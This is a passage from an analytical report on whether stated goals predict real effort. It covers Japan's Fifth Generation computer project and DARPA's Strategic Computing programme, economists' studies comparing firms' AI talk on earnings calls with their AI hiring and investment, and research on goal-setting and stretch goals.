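| 1993–94 | Moving the software to ordinary computers | 2.6 | 1.3 |

MITI planned 10 years of research but paid for 11, then added two more for a follow-on project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the first 11 years at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

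Ishikawa also writes that the project employed around 100 young engineers, but this badly understates the effort if it covers only ICOT's own staff. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that in fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 members and its subcontractors had another 500 people on the project. Two years later, ICOT had 40 members and the subcontractors had 50 people on the project.

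MITI's announcement was a good predictor of research effort. The ministry funded the project for a decade and increased its spending in each stage until the prototype was complete.

### Which targets the project met

The project roughly met its hardware targets. In 1992 ICOT reported about 1,000 processors "in total", which may combine several machines, since it built five models. An outside evaluator's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* put the speed at about 100 million inferences per second and judged that the project had "more than reached" its target. That judgement is generous, because 100 million was the bottom of MITI's range. The evaluator also conceded that these inferences "may not quite be" the ones in the original target. Furukawa did not expect a machine to reach the top of the range until about 2000.

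To get that far, the project had to change its programming language. It began with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but found that it had no basic way to describe many simultaneous steps. Its researchers designed a new language, KL1, and built the machines and software around it. A forecaster who judged the project by whether it kept to its original method would have recorded a failure, although the change probably saved the hardware target.

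The applications were much less successful. The best was a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and it settled some open problems in algebra. ICOT also built a program that took the facts of a criminal case and worked out the possible judgments, but Uchida wrote in 1994 that the ultimate goal of that research was "still very far away".

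ICOT's list of achievements contains no translation system. In 1992, ICOT still named natural language processing among the new fields to which it would apply its technology. By then it had more than 50 research themes, about 20 of them applications, and had to cut most of its themes as funding declined. The seven themes that Uchida describes in the follow-on project include neither expert systems for scheduling jobs nor tools for designing chips.

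### Why nobody bought the machines

A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated its results highly as academic work but found them too far from market needs for computer companies to turn into products within a few years.

One obstacle was that all the major software ran only on the project's own machines. Anyone who wanted the theorem prover needed a computer that was not on sale and could not run the programs a business already owned.

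Meanwhile, ordinary computers were getting faster. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for them, which reached 3.7 million inferences per second on a computer from the American company DEC. At that speed, about 27 such computers would match the special machine's 100 million. Linking them would waste some of their speed, and the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Even so, a buyer would have had little reason to choose hardware that could do only one kind of work.

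In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire found it disappointing that the project had no direct effect on Japan's computer manufacturers, although they had supplied its staff and worked as subcontractors. They knew the technology better than any other potential customer, so their lack of interest is stronger evidence against the machines than the doubts of outsiders.

### A scientific success or an economic failure

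The most enthusiastic evaluator wrote, in another *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, that the project had had "more impact than any other research project in computer science", and advised ICOT to put its software on commercial machines to reach the market at all.

Bibel called the economic impact in 1992 "probably close to zero", which would make the project a total failure by an economist's standard. He thought this was the wrong standard for basic research, whose effects take many years to appear. He saw a major benefit in the researchers who had trained at ICOT and made contacts abroad, which he thought Japan had previously lacked. About 30 people from the project moved to major Japanese universities between 1991 and 1993. ICOT also gave its software away, and by late 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded some of it, a respectable number for a research tool but a small one for a project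 that was supposed to change computing.

The overseas evaluators' praise needs some discounting because, according to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, the organisers expected them to be scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Gallaire had run a European laboratory that he said shared much of ICOT's spirit. This sympathy for the project makes the evaluators' criticisms more persuasive. Gallaire admired the science but wrote that he had never believed very significant parts of the "grand plan" could succeed.

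MITI thus came close to meeting its written goals but fell far short of what most people thought it had promised, probably because that was harder to do. Building a faster machine took a great deal of engineering, but chips were improving every year and the team could measure its progress. Nobody in 1981 knew how to make a computer understand language, and faster inference turned out not to be enough.

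### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's programme began as an argument between two of its managers, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper. Kahn wanted to pay for research in chips, computer design and AI without promising particular products. He compared a demand for such promises to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Cooper thought Congress would never pay hundreds of millions of dollars for research without such promises, and he wanted the programme to commit to military applications by specific dates.

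Cooper mostly got what he wanted. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed about $600 million over five years for a "broad line of machine intelligence technology" and three applications. The Army would get a driverless land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" and the Navy a system to help manage battles. Roland puts the spending at $1 billion over the decade to 1993, on top of DARPA's existing computing budget.

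The table shows how some of the goals in DARPA's plans turned out, according to Roland.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| A driverless vehicle that crosses 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scouts a target and reports back | Followed 1 km of road at about 3.5 km/h in May 1985; by 1987 DARPA no longer planned reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993 |
| Three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions per second by 1992 | Dropped from the 1987 plan |
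| General expert-system software that many applications could share | Failed; applications relied increasingly on software made for one job |
| Recognition of 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Exceeded |
| Understanding of written English | Exceeded |
| Machine intelligence | Not achieved |

DARPA had ended funding for speech recognition in 1976 because progress was too slow, whereas expectations for computer vision were very high when the new programme began. Speech recognition then beat its target, while computer vision fell furthest short. DARPA had funded research in both fields for years and still misjudged which problem was harder.

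### The driverless vehicle's milestones

Clint Kelly, who managed the applications, wanted the vehicle to force the pace of the research behind it, so its milestones were not neutral forecasts. He asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, thought their answers too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected strenuously, and he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard. Anyone who read his dates as DARPA's honest expectation would therefore have been too optimistic.

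In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration of its autonomous land vehicle for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland suggests that it may have wanted something to show at congressional budget hearings. The contractor, Martin Marietta, met the deadline. Its vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds and steered by sight for 870 metres, about 86% of the distance, when the rules required 75%. DARPA claimed that the vehicle was 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle, but the company's engineers called the demonstration preliminary in the title of their paper, *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (1985).

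The early date also kept the engineers from risking experimental technology, so they bought most of the parts ready-made. The research meant to improve the vehicle's vision had barely begun. Two universities received their contracts in January 1985, MIT received its contract in August, and three other groups did not start until 1986. So although DARPA met its milestone in full, the demonstration was weak evidence that the research was on course.

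### The pilot's assistant

The pilot's associate was to help plan missions, assess threats, monitor the aircraft's systems and understand spoken commands. DARPA's 1983 plan gave few numbers for it. The most concrete target was for expert systems to run at five times real time by 1993, so that a pilot could see in 20 seconds how the next 100 seconds might go.

Roland calls that plan's description of the system extremely vague. The Air Force later wrote requirements that one of its scientists described as "almost philosophical". These requirements gave the researchers freedom to change direction but included little that anyone could score.

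Speech recognition was one part that did have numerical targets. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out that DARPA chose these targets with the applications in mind. They were 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a noisy place such as a cockpit. The systems that beat the 10,000-word target were working with moderate background noise and a speaker under little stress. A fighter pilot in combat has neither, so that success is much weaker evidence of progress on the pilot's associate than on the Navy's system, whose users would sit at a headquarters or aboard a ship.

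### How the American programme compares with the Japanese one

Opinions on Strategic Computing are as divided as those on the Fifth Generation. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says it over-promised, under-delivered and faded into "embarrassed obscurity". Roland agrees that it never achieved machine intelligence but credits it with remarkable technical successes. DARPA kept the parts that worked and continued them as "high performance computing", but dropped the goal of building a thinking machine.

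Both governments underestimated cheap commercial computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, warned in a 1984 review for the Pentagon that AI was less ready than DARPA believed. He recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which the market was already improving. According to Roland, competition in personal computers eventually paid for far more research than DARPA's $1 billion did. It also helped produce the ordinary machines that made Japan's specialised ones unnecessary.

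### How much of the rivals' spending Japan caused

DARPA's managers used the Japanese announcement mainly to justify a programme they already wanted. Robert Kahn had been trying to increase his budget since he took over the computing office in 1979. He suggested the programme to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its own. The Reagan administration was already planning to double defence spending. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, gave competition with Japan as the reason for the money. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the stated threat, but the three main fields of research were the same. If Japan had been the real reason for the programme, the research plan should have changed more when the justification changed.

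Cooper and Robert Kahn had visited Japan and decided that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said, and he admitted to using the argument unabashedly in private talks with members of Congress.

Congress took the threat much more seriously. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had just published a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan would dominate AI, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that the $50 million he wanted for the first year was too little. Roland judges that the Japanese threat was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress, which approved it in December 1983.

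Congress was reacting to Japan's record as well as to MITI's announcement. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips, and the Pentagon had started a six-year, $320 million programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before Washington heard of the Fifth Generation project. Japan's earlier successes made the new goal believable. The same announcement from a country without that record would probably have caused much less alarm.

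American companies provide cleaner evidence, because they had no legislators to persuade and were spending their own money, so they had less to gain from exaggerating the threat. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, said that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" to the heads of computer firms. Partly in response, 18 industry leaders met in early 1982 and formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which invested $300 million over about eight years. These leaders too were worried about Japanese chips in general.

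Britain's response followed the announcement even more directly. Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation attended the conference in October 1981. The delegation concluded that Britain should imitate the Japanese approach rather than join. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, then designed the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction. Britain's computer industry was already in decline, so the government might well have acted anyway, but Japan seems to have determined the timing of its response and, to some extent, the form.

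Gallaire thought the enthusiasm behind ICOT's vision had led others around the world to act, though not necessarily to follow its approach. The American and British programmes fit that description, since both were broader than Japan's and relied less on logic programming.

Nobody can say exactly how much of Strategic Computing's $1 billion Congress would have approved without the Fifth Generation. MITI spent about $417 million on the project over its first 11 years. If the Fifth Generation announcement accounted for even 42% of Strategic Computing, it led to as much research spending in the United States as in Japan, before counting spending by the companies or Britain. This effect did not depend on whether Japan could build an intelligent machine. Congress gave Cooper the money because it thought Japan might succeed, although Cooper himself doubted it.

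## What listed companies say about AI compared with what they hire and spend

People still discuss Foxconn's million robots and Japan's Fifth Generation computers because those goals were unusually bold, so these cases cannot show how often an ordinary company does what it says. Economists have compared what hundreds or thousands of listed companies say about AI with their hiring and spending. Most of the statements come from earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results to investors and answer analysts' questions.

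Two findings seem to conflict. Boyuan Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, found that when an American firm outside the technology sector talks more than usual about investing in AI, it does not go on to employ more AI staff. "AI washing" means exaggerating or falsely claiming such investment. The San Francisco Fed, in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), found that investment grew about 25 percentage points faster in 2025 at firms that were positive about AI than at other firms. Most of the conflict arises because the two studies covered different firms and years.

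### How Li measured talk and hiring

Li used only executives' prepared remarks, because these contain what a firm has chosen to say. The vocabulary of AI changes quickly, so Li trained a program on each year's calls to find the 100 terms that executives used most similarly to "AI" that year. Li then used ChatGPT to answer eight questions about the passages containing those terms, including whether the firm was actively investing in AI, whether other companies were doing the work for it, and whether the work required staff with AI skills. Li kept only statements about in-house investment. A firm's score depends on how often AI terms appear in those statements, relative to the length of the remarks.

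Li's July 2025 draft counted statements about current investment, while Li's 2026 summary of *AI Washing* uses forward-looking plans, which are much closer to stated goals. A firm that describes a current project may have hired the staff before the call, so we have less reason to expect more hiring afterwards. Li reports the same main result with both measures, but the detailed estimates below come from the July draft.

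Li measured hiring by using employees' résumés to calculate the share of each firm's jobs that involved AI. In the July draft, a job counted if its description contained at least one AI term from that year's list. On average, these jobs made up 0.39% of a firm's total.

Li left out technology firms because their business may be selling AI. Li also left out firms with fewer than 100 employees in the data and firms that never discussed AI. This left 721 firms and 20,135 firm-quarters (one firm in one quarter) between 2016 and mid-2024.

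### Comparing firms, and comparing a firm with itself

In Li's data, companies that mention AI more often on their calls tend to have a larger share of their staff in AI jobs, but changes in how often a company mentions AI do not predict changes in that share. In an invented example, a large insurer mentions AI ten times on a typical call and has 2% of its staff in AI jobs, while a small furniture maker mentions AI once and has almost no AI staff. The insurer's mentions then go from 20 one year to five the next, while its AI staff stays at 2%.

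The table shows the sum of Li's estimates for a firm whose AI talk scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) higher in each of the previous eight quarters.

| Comparison | Difference in AI jobs as a share of all jobs |
|---|---|
| Between firms, whole period | 0.83 percentage points |
| Within a firm, whole period | 0.003 percentage points |
| Within a firm, before 2019 | 0.40 percentage points |
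| Within a firm, after 2019 | 0.06 percentage points |

The difference between firms is more than twice the average share of AI jobs, but it almost disappears within a firm. The within-firm estimates have margins of error small enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the one between firms.

Li suggests that lasting characteristics such as size, age and research intensity explain most of the difference between firms, but the comparison had already adjusted for sales, age and research spending. Something else that changes slowly must also matter, perhaps the kind of data a firm handles or its managers' long-standing interest in AI. Talk about AI therefore helps a forecaster identify which firms employ AI staff, even if the forecaster knows their size and research budgets, but it adds very little once the forecaster knows how many AI staff a firm has.

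The results within firms are better explained by a common cause of both AI talk and hiring than by talk leading to hiring. They are also evidence against the idea that firms talk more about AI when they have new hiring plans, at least plans they carry out within two years.

Before 2019, firms tended to hire after they talked about AI. Five of Li's eight estimates for that period are clearly above zero, compared with none for the later period. However, each estimate requires two years of earlier talk and the data begin in 2016, so the evidence for the earlier period covers hiring only from 2018 onwards. That is a short period to support a claim that firms used to be more reliable.

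Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, report the same contrast among about 2,300 firms in China, but their method is too weak for this to count as a replication. Their measure of action combines the quality of all a firm's patents, its intangible assets and its pay for technical staff, none of which is specific to AI. Their measure of talk also rises when a language model judges that a firm's slides exaggerate, which makes it a poor test of whether firms exaggerate.

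### Whether the hiring measure captures real research

Li checked the hiring measure against AI patents, because if the measure were mostly noise, talk about AI could not predict it even if every firm were honest. When a firm had one standard deviation more AI staff than usual, it applied for roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, and the total value of its patents rose even more. An application so soon after a hire probably reflects work that had already begun, but the link held for up to eight quarters. One standard deviation more talk about AI went with about 3% fewer patents.

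Li also used a narrower measure that counted only employees who had been named as inventors on AI patents. When a firm talked more about AI, it later had slightly fewer of these inventors. The drop is too small to suggest that talking about AI harms research, but the result makes it less likely that Li missed a hiring response by counting the wrong jobs.

### The 246 cases of talk without hiring

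In the newer version, Li identified 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a firm announced plans for in-house AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases were most common in manufacturing and among smaller firms that own less equipment and property.

In the July draft, between 5% and 25% of firm-quarters contained any qualifying talk. If the newer measure picks out a similar share, firms hired no one after between 6% and 32% of the quarters in which they talked. This range is rough because the two versions count different statements, but it suggests that talk followed by no hiring was less common than talk followed by at least some. A firm could also avoid being counted among the 246 by hiring a single specialist, however large its plans were.

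The incidents stop in mid-2022 because Li needed two years of hiring data after each one. All 246 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the boom in AI talk that followed was empty.

A firm may also have good reasons for not hiring. It could retrain existing staff, who might not update their résumés, or find that the project was a bad idea. Cao, Goldstein and colleagues (2024, in *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies*) studied 48,181 disclosures about AI investment plans and found that firms posted more AI jobs afterwards if their share price had risen on the news, and fewer if it had fallen. They think managers were learning from investors, partly because the pattern was stronger when the market reacted badly. But a one-standard-deviation difference in the market's reaction changed AI job postings by only about 0.8%, so such second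 thoughts probably explain little of the gap between talk and hiring.

Some firms understate their AI investment to keep it secret from competitors. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls this "AI hushing". A firm's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is doing nothing, as it was with Apple's car project.

### What firms gain and risk by exaggerating

Share prices give firms a reason to exaggerate about AI. In the newer version of Li's study, one standard deviation more talk about AI went with a 0.2% higher return over the three days around an earnings announcement. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $20 million. AI hiring had no immediate effect on the share price.

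Over a year, the order reversed. Talk about AI was associated with a loss of 1.9% instead of a gain, and one standard deviation more AI hiring with a gain of 9.3%. The hiring figure is uncertain, because the July draft put it at about 25% over 360 days. Firms that hire AI staff may also do well for other reasons, so these returns are better evidence of what investors reward than of what AI staff are worth.

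Firms seem to talk most about AI when a high share price is most useful to them. On calls in the week before they sold new shares, firms talked far more about AI without employing more AI staff, and investors rewarded the talk roughly seven times as much as usual. After the release of ChatGPT, talk about AI also rose much more at firms whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price, again without a matching rise in hiring. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to an AI plan that a firm announces just before it raises money.

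Specialist investors were less easily misled by talk about AI. In the July draft, funds that focus on AI were more likely to own shares in firms with more AI staff. They were also slightly more likely to own shares in firms that talked about AI on their calls, but not if the firm had no AI staff over the next year. The funds could not have known future staffing in advance, so they were probably using information from outside the calls.

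A firm that exaggerates to investors also risks a lawsuit, which gives it some reason to be accurate. The research firm Cornerstone counted seven AI-related class actions by American shareholders in 2023 and 16 in 2025, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). It had counted another 15 by the middle of 2026. But the United States has a few thousand listed firms, and about a fifth of them were mentioning AI in their calls by mid-2024. Even 30 suits a year would therefore affect only a few percent of the firms that mention AI.

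False claims about the present also carry more legal risk than plans that come to nothing, because it is much harder to prove that an executive who promised to build something never meant to. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, settled with two investment advisers that had misdescribed how they were using AI. They paid a combined $400,000, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The three cases that the SEC brought in August and September 2026 include allegations that two trading platforms did not exist (Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026)).

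### What the Federal Reserve economists found

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the number of sentences in which executives mentioned AI on earnings calls had increased more than fivefold, according to economists at the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. Over 30% of these sentences were optimistic and 10% were pessimistic (St. Louis Fed, *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*). The economists then compared the calls with the spending that firms reported in their annual filings, and concluded that capital and research spending did not appear to have risen similarly (St. Louis Fed, *AI Hype or Reality?*, 2024).

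The San Francisco Fed's letter of May 2026 has a more positive result. The bank's economists scored each earnings call by counting the positive words in sentences about AI, subtracting the negative ones, and dividing by the total number of sentences. A firm counted as "AI positive" in a quarter if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost no firms qualified in 2016, but nearly 25% did by the third quarter of 2025.

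These firms accounted for all the growth in research spending and capital spending (buildings and equipment) among listed companies since early 2024. Other firms' capital spending fell slightly.

The growth was extremely concentrated:

| Growth contributed by AI-positive firms, 2025 | Capital spending | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-positive firms | 11 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
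| Largest 1% of firms by assets | 10 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Remaining AI-positive firms | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |

Most of the large firms' contribution came from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. The San Francisco Fed acknowledges that many AI-positive firms did not increase their investment significantly.

A few companies can produce such a large average. Suppose that four of 100 AI-positive firms spend $100 billion each and increase this by 60%, while the other 96 spend $1 billion each and change nothing. The group's total spending rises by 48%. The 25-point gap is therefore good evidence of where the money went in 2025, but weak evidence of what a typical firm will do after its executives praise AI.

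The San Francisco Fed also compared each quarter's statements with investment growth up to the same quarter. Microsoft and Amazon had already been building data centres for some time, and their executives spoke well of AI while doing so. The comparison therefore shows that talk and spending went together in 2025, but not that the talk could have been used to predict the spending. Speaking well of AI is also not the same as having a goal, since an executive could do so without promising to build anything.

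Only part of this spending goes to research. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was $24 billion, mostly on servers, data centres and networking equipment. Like AI developers' spending, this also pays for serving customers, and the company cited strong demand from its cloud customers.

### Why the results differ

Timing explains most of the difference between the two Federal Reserve studies. When the St. Louis Fed published its post in October 2024, the available annual filings mostly covered 2023. The San Francisco Fed also found no positive result for that year, when investment grew more slowly at AI-positive firms than at others. Research spending at these firms began to grow faster only in early 2024. The economist Aakash Kalyani worked on both studies, so the more positive result does not come from a rival group.

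Spending increased enormously in 2025, so a forecaster would have been wrong to dismiss companies' talk about AI as empty in 2024. But spending did not rise at every firm that praised AI.

Li's result differs from the San Francisco Fed's mainly because they cover different sets of firms. Li excluded the technology sector, while the San Francisco Fed's result depends heavily on four technology giants. Li also weighted each firm's quarter equally, whereas the San Francisco Fed weighted firms by how much they invest. Both results can be correct if a few giants spent heavily while most other firms mainly talked about AI.

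The measures differ too. A retailer that adopts AI often rents it from Amazon or Microsoft instead of building its own. The fees are an operating cost, so they do not appear in the retailer's capital spending. Li also deliberately left out statements about AI that a firm gets from others. The fees do appear in Amazon's or Microsoft's revenue, and help to justify their next data centre. A smaller firm's AI plans may therefore be sincere and lead to real spending without raising any of the measures economists have used for that firm.

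Two years may also be too short a test. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls and found that roughly 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters for other discussions of productivity. If executives expect benefits from AI only in the distant future, some may reasonably put off hiring for it, though this would not excuse a firm that claims to be investing already.

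### Statements that do predict spending

Technical detail seems to be more informative than enthusiasm. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, scored earnings calls at 4,589 firms by how closely their wording resembled that of the most-cited recent computer science papers. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its capital spending grew about one percentage point faster for about a year, starting the next quarter. Like Li, Soto compared each firm with itself over time, and also adjusted for how often executives said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".

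The pattern also appears before ChatGPT, in data from 2004 to 2015, when spending growth in the following quarter was 1.5 percentage points higher. Soto also found no unusual spending in the six quarters before a firm's score rose, which makes it less likely that executives were just describing investment they had already made.

Soto's result is compatible with Li's because spending on equipment can rise while hiring doesn't, and Soto found no effect on the total number of employees over the following three years. A drug company could raise its score by describing the computing behind its cancer research, so the score doesn't measure AI alone. One percentage point is also a small effect, and capital spending includes much besides research. Even so, an executive who can explain which kind of model the firm is training has probably spoken to someone who is training one, so such details are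 probably better evidence of AI work than a general claim that AI will transform the business.

Earnings calls also help to predict investment in general. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, used ChatGPT to score the calls for how much managers expected their firms' overall capital spending to change. The score predicted actual capital spending for up to nine quarters and also helped to predict research spending. Firms with high scores later gave investors unusually poor returns.

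Executives therefore reveal real plans in these calls. Li's result for AI probably differs because it covers a narrower outcome, AI jobs, and because investors rewarded firms for mentioning a fashionable technology. A listed firm's overall investment plans and existing AI staff are a better starting point for forecasting its spending on AI research than how often its executives mention AI.

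## How setting a goal changes effort in organisations

Economists who study earnings calls struggle to tell whether a goal causes effort, because every firm in their data chose its own goals. Psychologists avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets a goal. They have run hundreds of such experiments, and most found that a specific, difficult goal makes people produce more. But most of the experiments tested individuals on simple tasks, and the evidence is weaker for complex work and whole organisations.

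### Goal-setting theory

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based goal-setting theory on experiments. Its central claim is that people with a specific, difficult goal outperform people told only to do their best, an instruction that lets each person decide what is good enough.

In a 2002 review of 35 years of research, Locke and Latham explained that a goal directs people's attention to the work that counts towards it, makes them try harder and keep going for longer, and leads them to look for better methods. This only works if they are committed to the goal, can reach it and get feedback on their progress. Conflicting goals weaken the effect.

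IZA, a German institute for labour economics, describes a fairly typical experiment by Sebastian Goerg and Sebastian Kube. A library in Bonn hired temporary workers to find about 35,000 books and move them to other shelves. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Those with a specific goal for the number of books per shift were 15% more productive than those without one.

Locke and Latham's review also reports meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In these, setting a specific, difficult goal raised output by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If output follows a bell curve, the average person with such a goal outproduces about 66% of people without one at the low end of that range, and about 79% at the high end. If goals had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

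### Why research may be different

The library workers already knew how to shelve books, so trying harder meant shelving more, but a researcher often does not know which method will work and may need months to find out. *Goals Gone Wild*, a critique of goal-setting research by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), points out that most studies used simple tasks with an obvious measure of output, such as the number of anagrams solved.

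The experiments also provide little evidence about budgets. Participants with a goal usually get no more time, money or help than the others, so the results show how hard people work with what they have. Research computing can cost an AI developer far more than its staff, and researchers can't get more chips by trying harder. A goal can increase spending on computing only if it influences whoever sets the budget.

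### Learning goals and performance goals

On a new and complex task, a performance goal (a target for results) can do harm. Locke and Latham discuss a simulation of air traffic control in which a performance goal interfered with learning the job. They recommend giving beginners a learning goal instead, such as finding a certain number of ways to do the task. People with a learning goal can end up with better results than people who aimed at results from the start, because they spend their early attempts working out what is effective.

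Ordóñez and colleagues doubt that managers can easily apply the advice to set learning goals for complex tasks. A manager has to judge whether a task is complex enough to need a learning goal, and then choose how difficult to make the goal. Targets for results may also help to win funding, a practical advantage that laboratory experiments leave out. Robert Cooper wanted dated applications in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme for this reason.

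Concrete goals can also make people cling to their current methods. Imperial College London's *Why your business goals are holding your team back* describes research in which people judged their chosen approach more effective once they had made progress with it. Reminding them to consider other approaches reduced this effect. Concrete goals do not always prevent a change of method. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, replaced its programming language to reach a numerical hardware target.

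### Management by objectives

Many organisations use a version of goal-setting called management by objectives, in which managers and staff agree on specific objectives and review progress. Robert Rodgers and John Hunter reviewed 70 of these programmes. According to OpenStax's *Management by Objectives*, productivity rose in 68 of them and fell in two, with an average gain of more than 40%.

The gain depended heavily on top managers' commitment to the programme. Productivity rose by 56% on average where commitment was strong and by about 6% where it was low. This is probably the most useful result here for a forecaster, because the organisations in both groups had stated objectives.

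The 40% is hard to attribute to the objectives alone. An organisation that introduces management by objectives often changes other things at the same time, and people are less likely to write up a programme that failed. In an earlier review, *Studies in MBO Effectiveness*, Kondrasuk (1981) analysed 185 studies and found that the better a study's design, the less it supported the method. The five well-controlled experiments leaned towards finding it ineffective.

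Similarly, top managers who are committed to a programme may also give it money and staff, so those resources could explain some of the difference between 56% and 6%. Managers' support is a good predictor of effort whether or not they do. For example, managers' refusals of compute predicted the fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team better than its ambitious goal did.

Surveys of companies are even weaker evidence. *The Relationship of Goal Setting to Organizational Profitability* (Terpstra and Rozell, 1994) found that companies that used goal-setting tended to be more profitable, but profitable companies can more easily afford elaborate management systems.

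### What stretch goals do to a simulated airline

A stretch goal looks unreachable with an organisation's present means, as Foxconn's goal of a million robots did. Managers who favour stretch goals argue that such goals force people to find entirely new methods, and usually cite famous companies that succeeded. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, object that these examples leave out the companies that set such goals and failed. They tested stretch goals in two experiments with a computer simulation of a start-up airline.

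Participants ran the airline for ten simulated years. Each quarter they set aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and services. The main difficulty was growing without letting service get worse, because new staff take time to train and unhappy customers leave. Everyone started with identical resources and nothing in the simulation was random, so all differences in profit came from the participants' decisions.

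The first experiment used managers on an executive business course, who worked in 39 teams of two or three. Some teams had a goal of $60 million in total profit over the ten years, and others had a goal of $315 million. The second used 59 students, who worked alone and earned small bonuses for meeting their goals. Gary and colleagues set the moderate goals at the level that half the participants in a pilot had reached when told to do their best, and the stretch goals at the level only the top tenth had reached. Everyone played three rounds, and only the third counted.

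| Total profit in the third round | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $112 million | $6 million | $138 million | $185 million |
| Average | $120 million | $144 million | $149 million | $362 million |
| Standard deviation | $113 million | $219 million | $115 million | $527 million |

Only 19% of the manager teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached them or came close. About 10% would have done so anyway if they were like the pilot participants, and the student figure represents only four people out of 30. So these experiments provide almost no evidence that a stretch goal makes success more likely.

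Stretch goals made participants' results much more varied. A few earned very large profits, while many others ended up far below the goal or close to bankruptcy. The students' average profit was more than twice as high with stretch goals, but the difference depended on so few people that it was not statistically significant. The ratio of the students' average profit to the spread of their profits was about half as high with stretch goals.

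Risk-taking partly explains this. Before the third round, students with stretch goals planned to take more risks than the others. They were also more likely to change a decision by over 30% from one quarter to the next, for example by ordering many more aircraft. Large changes occasionally led to a much better strategy, but they often made things worse because the business was so complicated.

Many of the others gave up on the goal. Both groups of students began with similar commitment, but by the third round it had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 out of 10 among those with stretch goals and risen slightly among the rest. Gary and colleagues model the target that people really aim for as a weighted average:

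*target in practice = commitment × assigned goal + (1 − commitment) × past performance*

Here commitment runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a team is assigned a goal of $315 million but made $15 million last time. With a commitment of 0.9, it aims for $285 million. If its commitment drops to 0.4, it aims for $135 million, even though the assigned goal has not changed. Using this formula, Gary and colleagues estimate that by the third round, students with stretch goals were aiming 47% below those goals, compared with 18% for students with moderate goals.

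Foxconn eventually replaced its robot target with a more modest one, but in the simulation the official goal stayed the same while people quietly aimed lower. A forecaster should therefore not take an unchanged goal as a sign of unchanged effort.

The experiments compared stretch goals with moderate ones and had no group without a goal, so they do not contradict the finding that goals help. Participants also ran a simulated airline for an afternoon, which is very different from running a laboratory for years. But the wider spread of results matters for forecasts about a whole industry. If ten companies pursue a stretch goal, most may do worse than they would have with a moderate one, while the best may do better. Forecasting whether anyone will succeed depends mostly on that best company.

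### The dispute over harmful effects

Ordóñez and colleagues compare goal-setting to a prescription drug, which works but has side effects that need monitoring. They think researchers and managers have exaggerated the benefits and largely ignored the harm.

One side effect of setting a goal is narrow focus. In an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, students corrected a paragraph with errors of both grammar and content. Students given a goal for one kind of error were less likely to correct both kinds than students told to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues see the same problem in the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be ready for 1970. Ford met these goals but skipped safety checks, and the fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

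Focusing on a narrow goal can also reduce research. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study which found that companies that frequently gave investors earnings forecasts met or beat analysts' expectations more often, but tended to spend less on research and development. If a company has a firm target for quarterly profit and a vague one for research, a forecaster should expect it to prioritise the profit target when money is short.

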